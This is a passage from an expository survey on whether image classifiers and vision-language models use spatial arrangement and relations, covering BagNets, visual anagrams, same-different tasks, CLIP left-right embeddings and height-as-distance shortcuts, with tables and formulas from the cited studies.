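With these two classes, softmax gives "bicycle" a probability of 68%. If someone cuts up the picture and puts the wheels at the top and the saddle on the ground, the network adds the same four numbers in a different order, so the average is still 1.5. All 24 possible orders give 68%. A picture of only four wheels has averages of 2 and 1, which give "bicycle" a probability of 73%, higher than for the real bicycle. Brendel and Bethge make the same point with an image of five unconnected wheels.

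BagNets did surprisingly well on ImageNet. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the figure rose to 87.6%.

The patches that carried the most evidence were often parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, but some were shortcuts. For the tench, a fish, the network often relied on fingers against a greenish background, because many photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish.

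### How closely ordinary networks resemble a bag of patches

BagNet's accuracy proves that a classifier can do without arrangement on ImageNet, but not that other networks do so. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution. In a BagNet they do not. If a hidden patch counts as zero in the example above, hiding a wheel lowers the evidence for "bicycle" by 0.5, hiding the handlebar lowers it by 0.25, and hiding both lowers it by exactly 0.75. In general, for changes $\delta_i$ to well-separated parts of an image $x$, the class evidence $\ell$ obeys

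$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

If a network checked whether the handlebar was above the front wheel, the effect of each part on the classification would depend on the other part. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart affected the classification almost independently. Their effects were less independent in deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152.

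Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm that keeps local features but loses their layout. Many of the scrambled images were hard for people to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This test favours VGG-16, because the algorithm uses that network's own internal values to define which features are the same. The method is also known not to work for ResNets and DenseNets, perhaps because they take larger spatial relations into account.

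### Texture against shape

Researchers had already disagreed about whether such networks use shape at all. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs predicted people's judgements of shape well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, report that people choose the shape of such images about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture in 70–80% of trials. ResNet-50 learned to use shape when its training images had textures unrelated to their labels, so its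 preference for texture came at least largely from the training data.

The test measures a preference between shape and texture, so a network can raise its shape score by getting worse at recognizing texture. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it inside the object, ordinary networks' shape scores rose without any change to the networks, by about as much as training on altered textures had raised them.

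A preference for shape does not imply attention to arrangement, because a fragment of outline, such as the curve of an ear, is also shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested local and overall shape separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes along the contour eliminated the networks' correct answers but caused people no difficulty.

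### Silhouettes put together wrongly

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder devised a cleaner test using animal silhouettes, which have no texture. *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials* (Samet, 2025) describes how they made the images. They cut each silhouette in two along a horizontal line and flipped the top half from left to right, so that an animal's head might end up above its hind legs. In the "fragmented" version, they also shifted the top half sideways, leaving two disjointed pieces. In the "Frankenstein" version, the halves met to form one continuous outline. Both versions kept nearly all of the local curves, but in the wrong places.

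People did much worse on both versions than on the intact silhouettes. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, the deep convolutional networks did about as well on the Frankenstein silhouettes as on the intact ones. Attempts to train the networks to use overall shape failed.

The size of the effect on people depends heavily on the silhouette. A symmetric outline, for example, looks the same after the flip. Samet selected silhouettes at the two extremes for a later experiment, which used a task with nine possible answers. The manipulation lowered people's accuracy by 23% to 50% for the strongly affected silhouettes, with a mean of 33.9%, and by a mean of 1.4% for the weakly affected ones.

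York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) presents the result as networks taking potentially dangerous shortcuts. The silhouettes are weak evidence for that because the right answer is unclear. A network that calls a wrongly assembled bear "bear" matches the label, and a person would give the same answer if asked what the bear had been before someone cut it up. The experiment shows that the networks were insensitive to arrangement, but it doesn't establish that their answers were wrong.

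Although the networks were insensitive to the arrangement of parts, Samet reports that they lost even more accuracy than people when Baker and Elder turned the silhouettes upside down. One likely reason is that turning a silhouette changes the direction of every local edge.

### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in a four-by-four grid. In one order the pieces form, for example, a wolf, and in another an elephant, so each picture has a correct answer. The pictures show nine kinds of animal, all in black paint on grey.

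The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step. At every step, the generator estimates the noise twice. The first estimate, $\epsilon_1$, treats the picture as an unfinished wolf. For the second, $\epsilon_2$, the program rearranges the pieces and treats the result as an unfinished elephant. It then moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places, an operation written $\Pi^{-1}$, and combines the two:

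$$\epsilon = \epsilon_1 + \Pi^{-1}(\epsilon_2)$$

Removing this combined noise moves the same pieces towards both animals at once.

A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. Over $N$ pairs, its configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right)$$

where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their labels, and the bold 1 equals one when both answers are right and zero otherwise. Random guessing among nine animals gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A perfect bag-of-pieces classifier would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same answer and could be right about only one of them.

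Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained models on 72 pairs. The table gives the scores of some of these models, with the number of pairs calculated from the percentages. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer.

| Model | Training | Pairs right, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
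| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 1 | 1.4% |

The DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families scored highest, and the best of them approached the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. BagNets can detect the seams where pieces meet, so their scores make it unlikely that a network can solve the anagrams from the seams. A set of 1,440 pairs gave nearly the same scores as the original 72, with a correlation of 0.99.

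ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, when guessing would solve about one, so it must have used arrangement to some extent, or at least relations over longer distances than a BagNet can detect. A later summary in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) says that convolutional networks and transformers trained on labels "fail" this test, which is too strong for ResNet-50.

Networks could also score low because they have trouble with the painted style. A network that classified each picture correctly half the time, independently of its partner, would solve a quarter of the pairs, close to the score of the labelled ViT-B/16. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram pictures. That makes the style a less likely explanation, although a network that classifies both pictures of a pair as "wolf" also gets one right without using arrangement.

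### Which training helps

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of how many anagrams a model solves. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 solved more than three times as many as the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, although their ImageNet accuracies are similar, at 75.0% and 76.4% respectively.

Three methods that make networks rely more on shape than on texture also produced modest or no gains on the anagrams, although all three substantially raised the shape-against-texture score. One trains on images with altered textures, another trains on images with small changes designed to cause errors, and the third keeps only the strongest responses in each layer. Across all the models, the shape-against-texture and anagram scores had a correlation of 0.64.

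Doshi and colleagues credit training that makes a network connect part of an image with the whole. DINOv2 trains one copy of a network, the student, to match the output of another copy, the teacher. The student receives a small crop of an image and the teacher receives a larger one. In SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, the caption describes the whole image even when the network receives only a crop. Training a network to fill in missing pixels, which also requires no labels, was not enough on its own. This explanation fits the ranking, but the models also differ in their training images, and Doshi and colleagues did not retrain one network with only the training objective changed.

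Scores also varied with the type of position encoding. The ordinary ViT-B/16, which uses learned absolute encodings, scored 23.6%, compared with 38.9% for a version with relative encodings and 51.4% for one with rotary encodings. Adding absolute encodings to the rotary ones did not change the score. The encodings explain these differences only if the models were otherwise trained alike.

Models that scored higher on using arrangement also tended to rely more on the object and less on the background. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the shape-against-texture score. Larger and better-trained models may do well on both the arrangement and background tests, so the correlation does not prove that using arrangement reduces reliance on the background.

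### Where the arrangement is computed

In a transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so an experimenter can block the exchange at a chosen distance and measure the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 256 patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps. The two-step limit leaves 13 patches, counting the patch itself. A puzzle piece is about four and a half patches wide, so most patches received little information from other pieces. The anagram score dropped sharply, and it dropped most when the restriction applied to a block of layers in the middle of the network.

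When each patch could instead attend only to patches farther away, the score hardly changed. The long-range exchange in the middle blocks is therefore necessary for solving the anagrams and nearly sufficient. When several blocks were restricted at once, the score also fell most if those blocks were in the middle, for all four sizes of DINOv2. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

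A second test works for any kind of network. Doshi and colleagues compared each layer's embeddings for three kinds of picture pairs: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar embeddings. Pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar just past the midpoint, and by the last layer similarity depended only on the animal. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most in every layer.

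A network can represent how an object's parts fit together in its middle layers only if those layers still encode the parts' positions. *When Models See Wholes* reports that high-scoring models preserve the layout of positions into their deeper layers, while attention to distant patches changes the representation of each patch's contents.

### Scrambling features inside a network

Most of the evidence against convolutional networks comes from networks trained on photographs and then tested on something else. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether such networks can learn to use arrangement when the training images require it. They used photographs of animals, ImageNet, and 75,471 hand-drawn sketches of 125 kinds of object. Sketches have no texture, so a network can learn only from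 their lines and how those lines are arranged.

Cutting up an image also damages the parts themselves, so Farahat and colleagues scrambled features inside the network instead. They trained a base network whose units each took input from only a small square of the image, as in a BagNet, and froze it. They then trained a second convolutional network on the base network's feature maps, either leaving the features in their original places or shuffling their locations in the same way for every image.

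With the features in their original positions, the second network raised accuracy a lot on the sketches but only a little on the photographs. Most of this gain disappeared when the network's filters were only one unit wide, so it came mainly from combining features from different places, not from the extra layers. With the features shuffled, accuracy did not improve on the photographs, and it improved less on the sketches, only for base units with receptive fields of 11 or 23 pixels. The shuffle kept all the information but separated neighbouring features, and a convolutional filter can combine only features within the area it covers.

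Shuffling the features at test time also lowered performance severely on sketches but only slightly on the animal photographs. Swapping only neighbouring features lowered it much less, so it was the large-scale layout that mattered.

The effect of shuffling varied widely between ImageNet classes. For each class, Farahat and colleagues divided the F1 score (a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms) after shuffling by the score before it, so a ratio of 1 would mean no damage. For base units with receptive fields of 11 pixels, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Scores fell relatively little for zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, but much more for water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. A single network can therefore rely heavily on arrangement for some classes and very little for others, a difference that an average over all classes hides.

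The networks still did not use the shape of the whole object. Giving the base units regions larger than 47 by 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, helped little even on sketches. In another test, Farahat and colleagues kept cropping each picture towards its corners as long as the network classified it correctly. The network with the largest regions recognised objects from the smallest crops, such as a zebra's face. It had apparently learned more distinctive parts from these larger regions, and needed only one of them to recognise an object.

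### Architecture and training

A BagNet ignores arrangement because its architecture cannot compare distant patches, however it is trained. ResNet-50 has no such limit. Farahat and colleagues' sketches show that convolutional networks can learn how nearby parts fit together, and faces provide further evidence. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested two networks trained to identify people. Moving the eyes apart or changing the distance between nose and mouth altered the networks' representations more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's. The comparison depends on how far the experimenters moved the features, but a bag-of-patches model could hardly have registered the spacing.

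When a convolutional network trained on photographs ignores arrangement, the main cause is its training task. Local features were enough to get the labels right, and they are easier to learn than relations across the image. Farahat and colleagues favour this explanation, which they attribute to Malhotra and colleagues (2022), over the idea that convolution itself is the cause. They add that medium-sized parts may be best for naming objects, because tiny features occur in too many classes and complete outlines vary too much within a class.

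Training seems to matter for transformers too, since the two ViT-B/16 models, which were trained differently, including on different data, scored 23.6% and 77.8%. The position codes suggest that architecture also affects how easily a network learns arrangement. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several transformers use shape cues to tell an object from its background, but many networks remain far from human ability. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found that most of more than 1,000 models struggled to recognise objects from broken outlines, while people still reached 50% accuracy with only 35% of the fragments left.

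It is an open question whether a convolutional network could match the best transformers on the anagrams. In Doshi and colleagues' comparison, all the DINOv2 models and all the models trained with text were transformers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of their training from the effect of attention. Training a ResNet on the same images and captions as SigLIP and testing it on the same 72 pairs would help answer this.

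## Why relations between objects are hard to classify

A network can use a wheel or a beak as evidence of what an object is, even if it ignores how the parts fit together. But some labels depend only on how objects relate, such as whether two shapes are the same, whether a cup is to the left of a plate, or which of two chairs is farther away. Detecting a cup in the image provides no evidence about which side of the plate it is on.

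### Why no single feature is enough

Matthew Ricci of Brown University described sameness in Quanta Magazine (2021) as roughly the simplest question one can ask about an image where the answer does not depend on the image's features. Two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* contrasts this with ordinary classification, where a description of the object is enough to choose the label. To classify a relation, the network has to describe two objects and then compare the descriptions.

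A small example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that each picture has a shape on the left and a shape on the right, and that each shape is either A or B. The pictures AA and BB are "same", and AB and BA are "different". Seeing an A on the left leaves both answers equally likely. Adding up evidence from the two sides does not help either. If *f* is the evidence from the left shape and *g* the evidence from the right one, then

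$$\underbrace{f(A)+g(A)}_{AA}+\underbrace{f(B)+g(B)}_{BB}=\underbrace{f(A)+g(B)}_{AB}+\underbrace{f(B)+g(A)}_{BA}$$

Together, the two "same" pictures have the same total as the two "different" ones, so no threshold can have both "same" pictures above it and both "different" pictures below it. This is the exclusive-or problem from LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, with the labels reversed.

Left and right are easier to classify if the objects always occupy the same two places, because the network then only has to detect whether the cup is in the left-hand place. When the pair can appear anywhere in the frame, the network has to compare the two positions, unless something else predicts the label, as the pair's height did in the Red-Green experiment. Near and far add another difficulty because a photograph is flat, so the network can only infer distance from other cues.

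### Same or different

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine small convolutional networks on 23 problems from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of simple line drawings. Each problem had a million training images. Some problems depended on a spatial relation, such as whether one shape was inside another, and others on whether shapes were the same. The networks did worse on the sameness problems, and on some of these even the best network scored little better than chance. The hardest problem was to recognise when one shape was the mirror image of the other. People learned that rule from about six examples on average, according to Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*.

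The 23 problems use different drawings, which might explain the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test that used the same images for both kinds of question. Each image contained small squares of random black and white pixels on a blank background. One network classified two squares as side by side or one above the other, and another classified them as identical or different. The researchers trained each network on 20 million images and repeated the training ten times for each setting.

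The networks learned the spatial relation almost immediately in every run. Sameness was much harder to learn, especially in larger images. When the area in which the squares could appear was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never rose above chance. Making the squares larger had no visible effect, although the number of possible patterns grows from 512 for a square of 3 × 3 pixels to about 560 trillion for one of 7 × 7.

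If the networks had memorised patterns, larger squares should have been harder to learn. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates" instead. A filter with positive weights over one region and matching negative weights over another gives zero when the same pattern fills both regions. Some pairs of different patterns also give zero, so a network would need several such filters. But each template works for only one displacement between the squares. For squares of 4 × 4 pixels, widening the area from 30 to 180 pixels raises the number of possible displacements from about 2,700 to about 125,000. A filter that detects two things side by side doesn't depend on an exact displacement, which would explain why the spatial question was easy.

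The explanation is a hypothesis based on how easily the networks learned, and the researchers did not look for the templates inside them. It also implies that adding more squares should hardly matter, but final accuracy fell somewhat. Another experiment supports the idea that comparing objects within one image is what makes the task hard. When the researchers put each square in a separate image and processed the two images with copies of the same network, learning became easy at every size.

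Larger networks later passed the original test. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, asked whether those networks had learned sameness or only how to compare the kind of shape in the training set. They trained ResNet-50 on 28,000 images of randomly generated outlines and tested it on nine new sets of shapes with the same rule. They measured the probability that the network scores a random "same" image higher than a random "different" one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

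ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new outlines of the original kind and above 0.8 on polygons and open shapes, which look similar to the originals. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on shapes with thicker lines, and 0.7 or lower on filled shapes, randomly coloured shapes, arrows and bent lines.

More varied training helped less than one might expect. In a later experiment, Puebla and Bowers trained networks on all ten sets at once and also taught them to judge whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. On four new sets of shapes, the networks judged left and right almost perfectly. When judging whether shapes were the same, they scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for rectangles and 0.7 or lower for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. They erred mostly by calling different shapes the same.

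Many of these "different" pairs are very similar. Two pairs of connected squares, for instance, may differ only in which corners touch. A network that compared shapes coarsely would call them the same, but coarse comparison cannot fully explain the errors, because the networks did distinguish bent lines that differed just as subtly when training included them. The connected squares are the same bent lines with one horizontal stroke added, and that stroke caused many errors. Processing the two shapes separately raised the score on the connected squares above 0.8 but did not produce reliable results on every set.

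Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks could not learn sameness. A year later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) reported much better transfer in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They compared ResNet-50 with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, starting each from random weights, weights trained on ImageNet labels, or CLIP weights. They then trained each network further on one of four kinds of object: closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. Each training set had 6,400 images, and the test objects were always new. Both networks stayed at chance on squiggles when they started from random weights. The table shows the median accuracy of the CLIP transformer over five training runs.

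| Trained on | Tested on squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The plainest training images gave the best transfer. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so a network can compare only their shapes. In the coloured set, two "different" objects differed in shape, colour and texture, so comparing any one of the three was enough. The researchers then tested the transformer on objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes. After training on coloured shapes, it called 89% of these pairs "same", compared with 2% after training on the same shapes in plain grey. A network can therefore learn to compare objects by colour or texture instead of shape.

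Transformers from this experiment also scored 80–90% on rendered scenes of 3D objects on a table, where two copies of an object differ in rotation and lighting, so the transformer trained on squiggles was not just matching pixels. CLIP's ResNet-50, trained on squiggles, scored 82–87% on the other three kinds of flat object but did not transfer consistently to the 3D scenes. Success also depended somewhat on luck, since one of the five transformers trained on squiggles did much worse than the others.

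These results weaken Puebla and Bowers's conclusion but do not quite contradict it. Puebla and Bowers used networks trained on ImageNet or sketches, not on CLIP's captioned images, and Tartaglini and colleagues did not use the arrows or bent lines that had caused the most trouble. Convolutional networks may also be able to learn the same-different relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

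### Why matching images to sentences can lose the relation

Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on the relation. Without such training, CLIP chooses a label by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of several sentences. It can tell "a cup to the left of a plate" from "a plate to the left of a cup" only if the two images have different embeddings and the embeddings of the two sentences differ in a matching way.

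Neither follows from recognising the objects. Studies of CLIP-like models have found that their embeddings combine concepts almost by addition. If $v_{\text{cup}}$ and $v_{\text{plate}}$ are the contributions of the two objects, an embedding that was exactly their sum would be the same for both arrangements:

$$z(\text{cup left of plate}) = v_{\text{cup}} + v_{\text{plate}} = v_{\text{plate}} + v_{\text{cup}} = z(\text{plate left of cup})$$

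Real embeddings are only nearly additive, so a small part of an image's embedding may still depend on the arrangement. Suppose the cup contributes (1, 0, 0), the plate contributes (0, 1, 0), and the arrangement adds 0.2 or −0.2 in the third place. The two images have the embeddings (1, 1, 0.2) and (1, 1, −0.2). To compute a score, the model multiplies the corresponding numbers in the image and sentence embeddings and adds the products. A sentence with the embedding (1, 1, 0) scores 2 with both images, even though their embeddings differ. A sentence with the embedding (1, 1, 0.5) would score 2.1 with the first image and 1.9 with the second, so its scores could distinguish them.

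### Missing from the embedding or out of reach

A score at chance is compatible with either failure. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) separated the two in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, using ten image-text models from the CLIP family and its successors. They relied on the fact that mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right. For an image $I$ with mirror image $FI$, they split the embedding into

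$$z^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) + z(FI)\big), \qquad z^{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

In the example above, assuming that mirroring changes nothing else, $z^{+}$ is (1, 1, 0) and $z^{-}$ is (0, 0, 0.2). A photograph and its mirror image have the same $z^{+}$, so anything that distinguishes them must be in $z^{-}$.

The first test used 412 photographs from the What's Up collection, each showing one object on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. A linear probe trained on $z^{-}$ distinguished left from right with 77–99% accuracy, depending on the model. When the models' own matching scores were used to choose between two photographs for one caption, accuracy averaged 50.2%. So for these photographs, the embedding contained the relation, but the matching score did not use it.

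Rewording the captions hardly helped. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for each model, picked the pair that worked best on half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Nine of the ten models stayed near chance, with median accuracies of 49–56%, while the tenth, a convolutional network, reached 68%. The caption embedding space contains directions that separate left from right with 69–97% accuracy, but the embeddings of ordinary sentences about left and right do not point in those directions.

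Adding more captions about left and right did not fix this either. Researchers trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images, and the models' average accuracy was 50.0%. Even when every training caption stated a true relation, the embeddings of the "left" and "right" captions remained almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.987. The two words occur in nearly the same contexts, and training seldom requires the model to separate them. The result may depend on the data and the method, since earlier researchers had raised the score on another test from 49% to 56–57% by training on images paired with left-right swaps.

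The second test gave a different result. The researchers pasted two objects on a plain background and moved them around a common centre in quarter turns, keeping each object upright. This produced 1,200 images in which only the relation varied. A direction fitted to the embeddings distinguished objects side by side from objects one above the other almost perfectly, but it identified which object was on the left only 46–59% of the time.

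The models' patch features, which they combine into the final embedding, still carried this information. To read it, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou weighted each patch's features $p_j$ by its horizontal position $x_j$, which runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right:

$$X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j\, p_j$$

For example, a row of three patches might have the cup on the left, nothing in the middle and the plate on the right. If each object's patch matches its own name with a strength of 1, the formula gives the plate a value of 1/3 and the cup a value of −1/3. The plate's value minus the cup's is 2/3, and the positive sign indicates that the cup is on the left. Swapping the objects makes the difference negative. With a similar sum for vertical position, this method identified all four relations in the pasted images with 81–99% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

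The comparison somewhat favours the patch features, because that method uses the names of both objects. A probe that reads a fixed direction in the embedding does not, and without the names it is hard to tell which object should be on the left. In the What's Up photographs, the choice of objects may have helped the probe, since the first object could rest on or fit under the other. Some of the contrast between the two tests could come from this difference rather than from information the embeddings lost. On cluttered photographs from another collection, probes on the embedding also stayed near chance, at 48–53%.

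Adding the position-weighted features to the ordinary score raised the models' accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% without any further training. Here, accuracy means how often, in a collection of 118,287 photographs, a model scored an image showing the requested left-right relation above images of the same two kinds of object in the reverse order. These figures assume that the user supplies the two objects and the relation separately. When a simple program had to extract them from a sentence, average accuracy was 63%, because the program often failed to find them.

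### Height in the picture as a substitute for distance

Many current vision-language models pass image features to a language model, which can use many patches at once and writes an answer instead of choosing between ready-made sentences. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung et al., 2026) found that such models have their own geometric shortcut. When asked which of two objects is farther away, they tend to choose the one higher in the picture.

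The cue comes from perspective. For a level camera at height $h$ above flat ground, a point on the ground at distance $Z$ appears

$$y = \frac{f h}{Z}$$

pixels below the horizon, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a camera 1.5 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point three metres away is 500 pixels below the horizon and a point six metres away is 250 pixels below it. The farther point is higher in the picture. On a ceiling 1.5 metres above the camera, the same distances put the points 500 and 250 pixels above the horizon, so the farther one is lower. Height is therefore real evidence of distance for objects standing on the same floor, but it misleads when a nearby lamp hangs above a distant chair.

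In photographs, the farther of two objects usually appears higher in the image. Min and colleagues checked how often this held in the distance questions of two existing benchmarks. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of questions, lower in 10.7%, and at nearly the same height in the rest. Always choosing the higher object as the farther one would correctly answer 88% of the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where the heights clearly differ. In CV-Bench-3D, the farther object was lower in 10.8% of questions.

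Every model tested did worse when height in the picture conflicted with distance from the camera. But photographs contain other cues, such as apparent size and one object hiding another, and the conflicting questions might simply be harder. The researchers therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated pictures of a corridor that looks symmetrical from the camera. Two objects each move through 16 positions around the corridor's floor, walls and ceiling while staying at a fixed distance from the camera, which gives 256 combinations. Moving an object from floor to ceiling changes its height in the picture but not the correct answer.

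The table compares accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench with scores in the tunnel. The tunnel score is the average probability that a model assigns to the correct answer on yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. "Further training" means training on two million additional examples about spatial relations.

| Model | Photographs, height agrees | Photographs, height conflicts | Tunnel, height agrees | Tunnel, height conflicts |
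|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 77.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, further training | 60.9% | 24.0% | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 50.4% | 47.1% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, further training | 60.7% | 41.1% | 87.5% | 74.9% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 94.8% | 88.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored well below 50% in the tunnel when height conflicted with distance, so it favoured the wrong answer. The original NVILA model was close to guessing in both cases, so its small gap is less encouraging than it looks. The far larger Qwen3-VL-235B kept most of its accuracy in the tunnel but lost more than 30 percentage points on the conflicting photographs, so its problem with the photographs probably involves more than height.

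Min and colleagues report mixed effects of more training data on the bias, although their abstract says that the bias grows. NVILA's gap in the tunnel rose from 3 points to 27 after 400,000 examples, then fell to 13 after two million. On EmbSpatial-Bench, training on two million examples slightly narrowed the gap for two of the three models but widened it for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 22 points to 37. That model became more accurate on photographs where height agreed and less accurate where it conflicted. Its overall score rose because the questions where height agreed are far more common.

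The researchers also looked for the confusion inside the models. They asked a question about two objects, swapped the objects' order in the question and recorded how a middle layer's values changed. Averaging these changes over many images gave one direction $\mu$ for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close". They then computed

$$\text{entanglement} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\cos(\mu_{\text{above}},\mu_{\text{far}}) + \cos(\mu_{\text{below}},\mu_{\text{close}}) - \cos(\mu_{\text{above}},\mu_{\text{close}}) - \cos(\mu_{\text{below}},\mu_{\text{far}})\big]$$

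The score would be 0 if a model represented height and distance in unrelated directions, and 1 if it represented "above" and "far" in exactly the same direction, with "below" and "close" in the opposite one. NVILA scored 0.55 after training on two million examples. RoboRefer, which started from the same base model, scored 0.36 and did much better on conflicting photographs. Its training used more than 20 million examples, some with measured depth, so it is unclear from this comparison which part of the training helped.

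Models that represented "far" more consistently from one image to the next were also more accurate on the conflicting questions. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.80 on the two benchmarks, even though the researchers measured consistency on tunnel images. They tested only open models, so the study gives no estimate of the bias in the leading commercial systems.

### Scores that need no image

A model can also answer a spatial question correctly without using the picture. Cups are usually on tables, so the answer to "Is the cup on the table?" is often "yes". In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,400 multiple-choice questions about realistic scenes. The best model scored 54.9%, people scored 87.6%, and random choice would score 25%. The model's 30 points above random choice need not all come from vision, because the wording of a question or its options can make one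 answer more likely.

The simplest control is to ask the same questions with a blank image. If a model scores 70% with the real images and 62% with blank ones, only about eight points of its score depend on the images. A photograph from a different question is a useful second control, because a model may behave oddly when given a blank image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) treats removing visual information as the deciding test of spatial reasoning. It uses five image controls alongside probes, since a probe can find a relation in a model's internal values even if the model's answers do not depend on the image.

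Accuracy on yes-or-no questions should be compared with the score from always giving the same answer. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 895 such questions. The answer to 566 of them was "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 63.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.2% overall, with 79.7% on the "yes" questions and 59.3% on the "no" questions. Those last two figures would add up to about 100% if a model ignored both the question and the image. GPT-5.4's add up to 139%, so it used some information, but part of that could have come from the wording of the questions.

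Sousa and colleagues also had another model compare each written explanation with a list of the objects and relations in the scene. Four of the nine models were right at least 79% of the time but had shortcut rates above 39%, meaning they often gave correct answers with explanations that did not fit the scene. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than a test with blank images would give, because a model may use the picture and still give a poor explanation, and some of the models wrote very little.

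Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's controls revealed a different kind of misleading score. One of their models had to choose between a photograph and its mirror image to match a left-right caption. It correctly chose the original 63.1% of the time, but when given the opposite caption, it still chose the original 62.1% of the time. The model tended to choose unmirrored photographs almost regardless of the caption. A blank image could not have exposed this bias, because it depends on the content of the picture.

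A model that uses the height shortcut would also pass a blank-image test. It always chooses the higher object, so it needs the image to locate the objects, and its score would drop without one. That drop would look like evidence that the model estimates distance. To rule out the shortcut, a test has to keep the distances fixed and change the heights, as SpatialTunnel does.

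## How failing configurations are found

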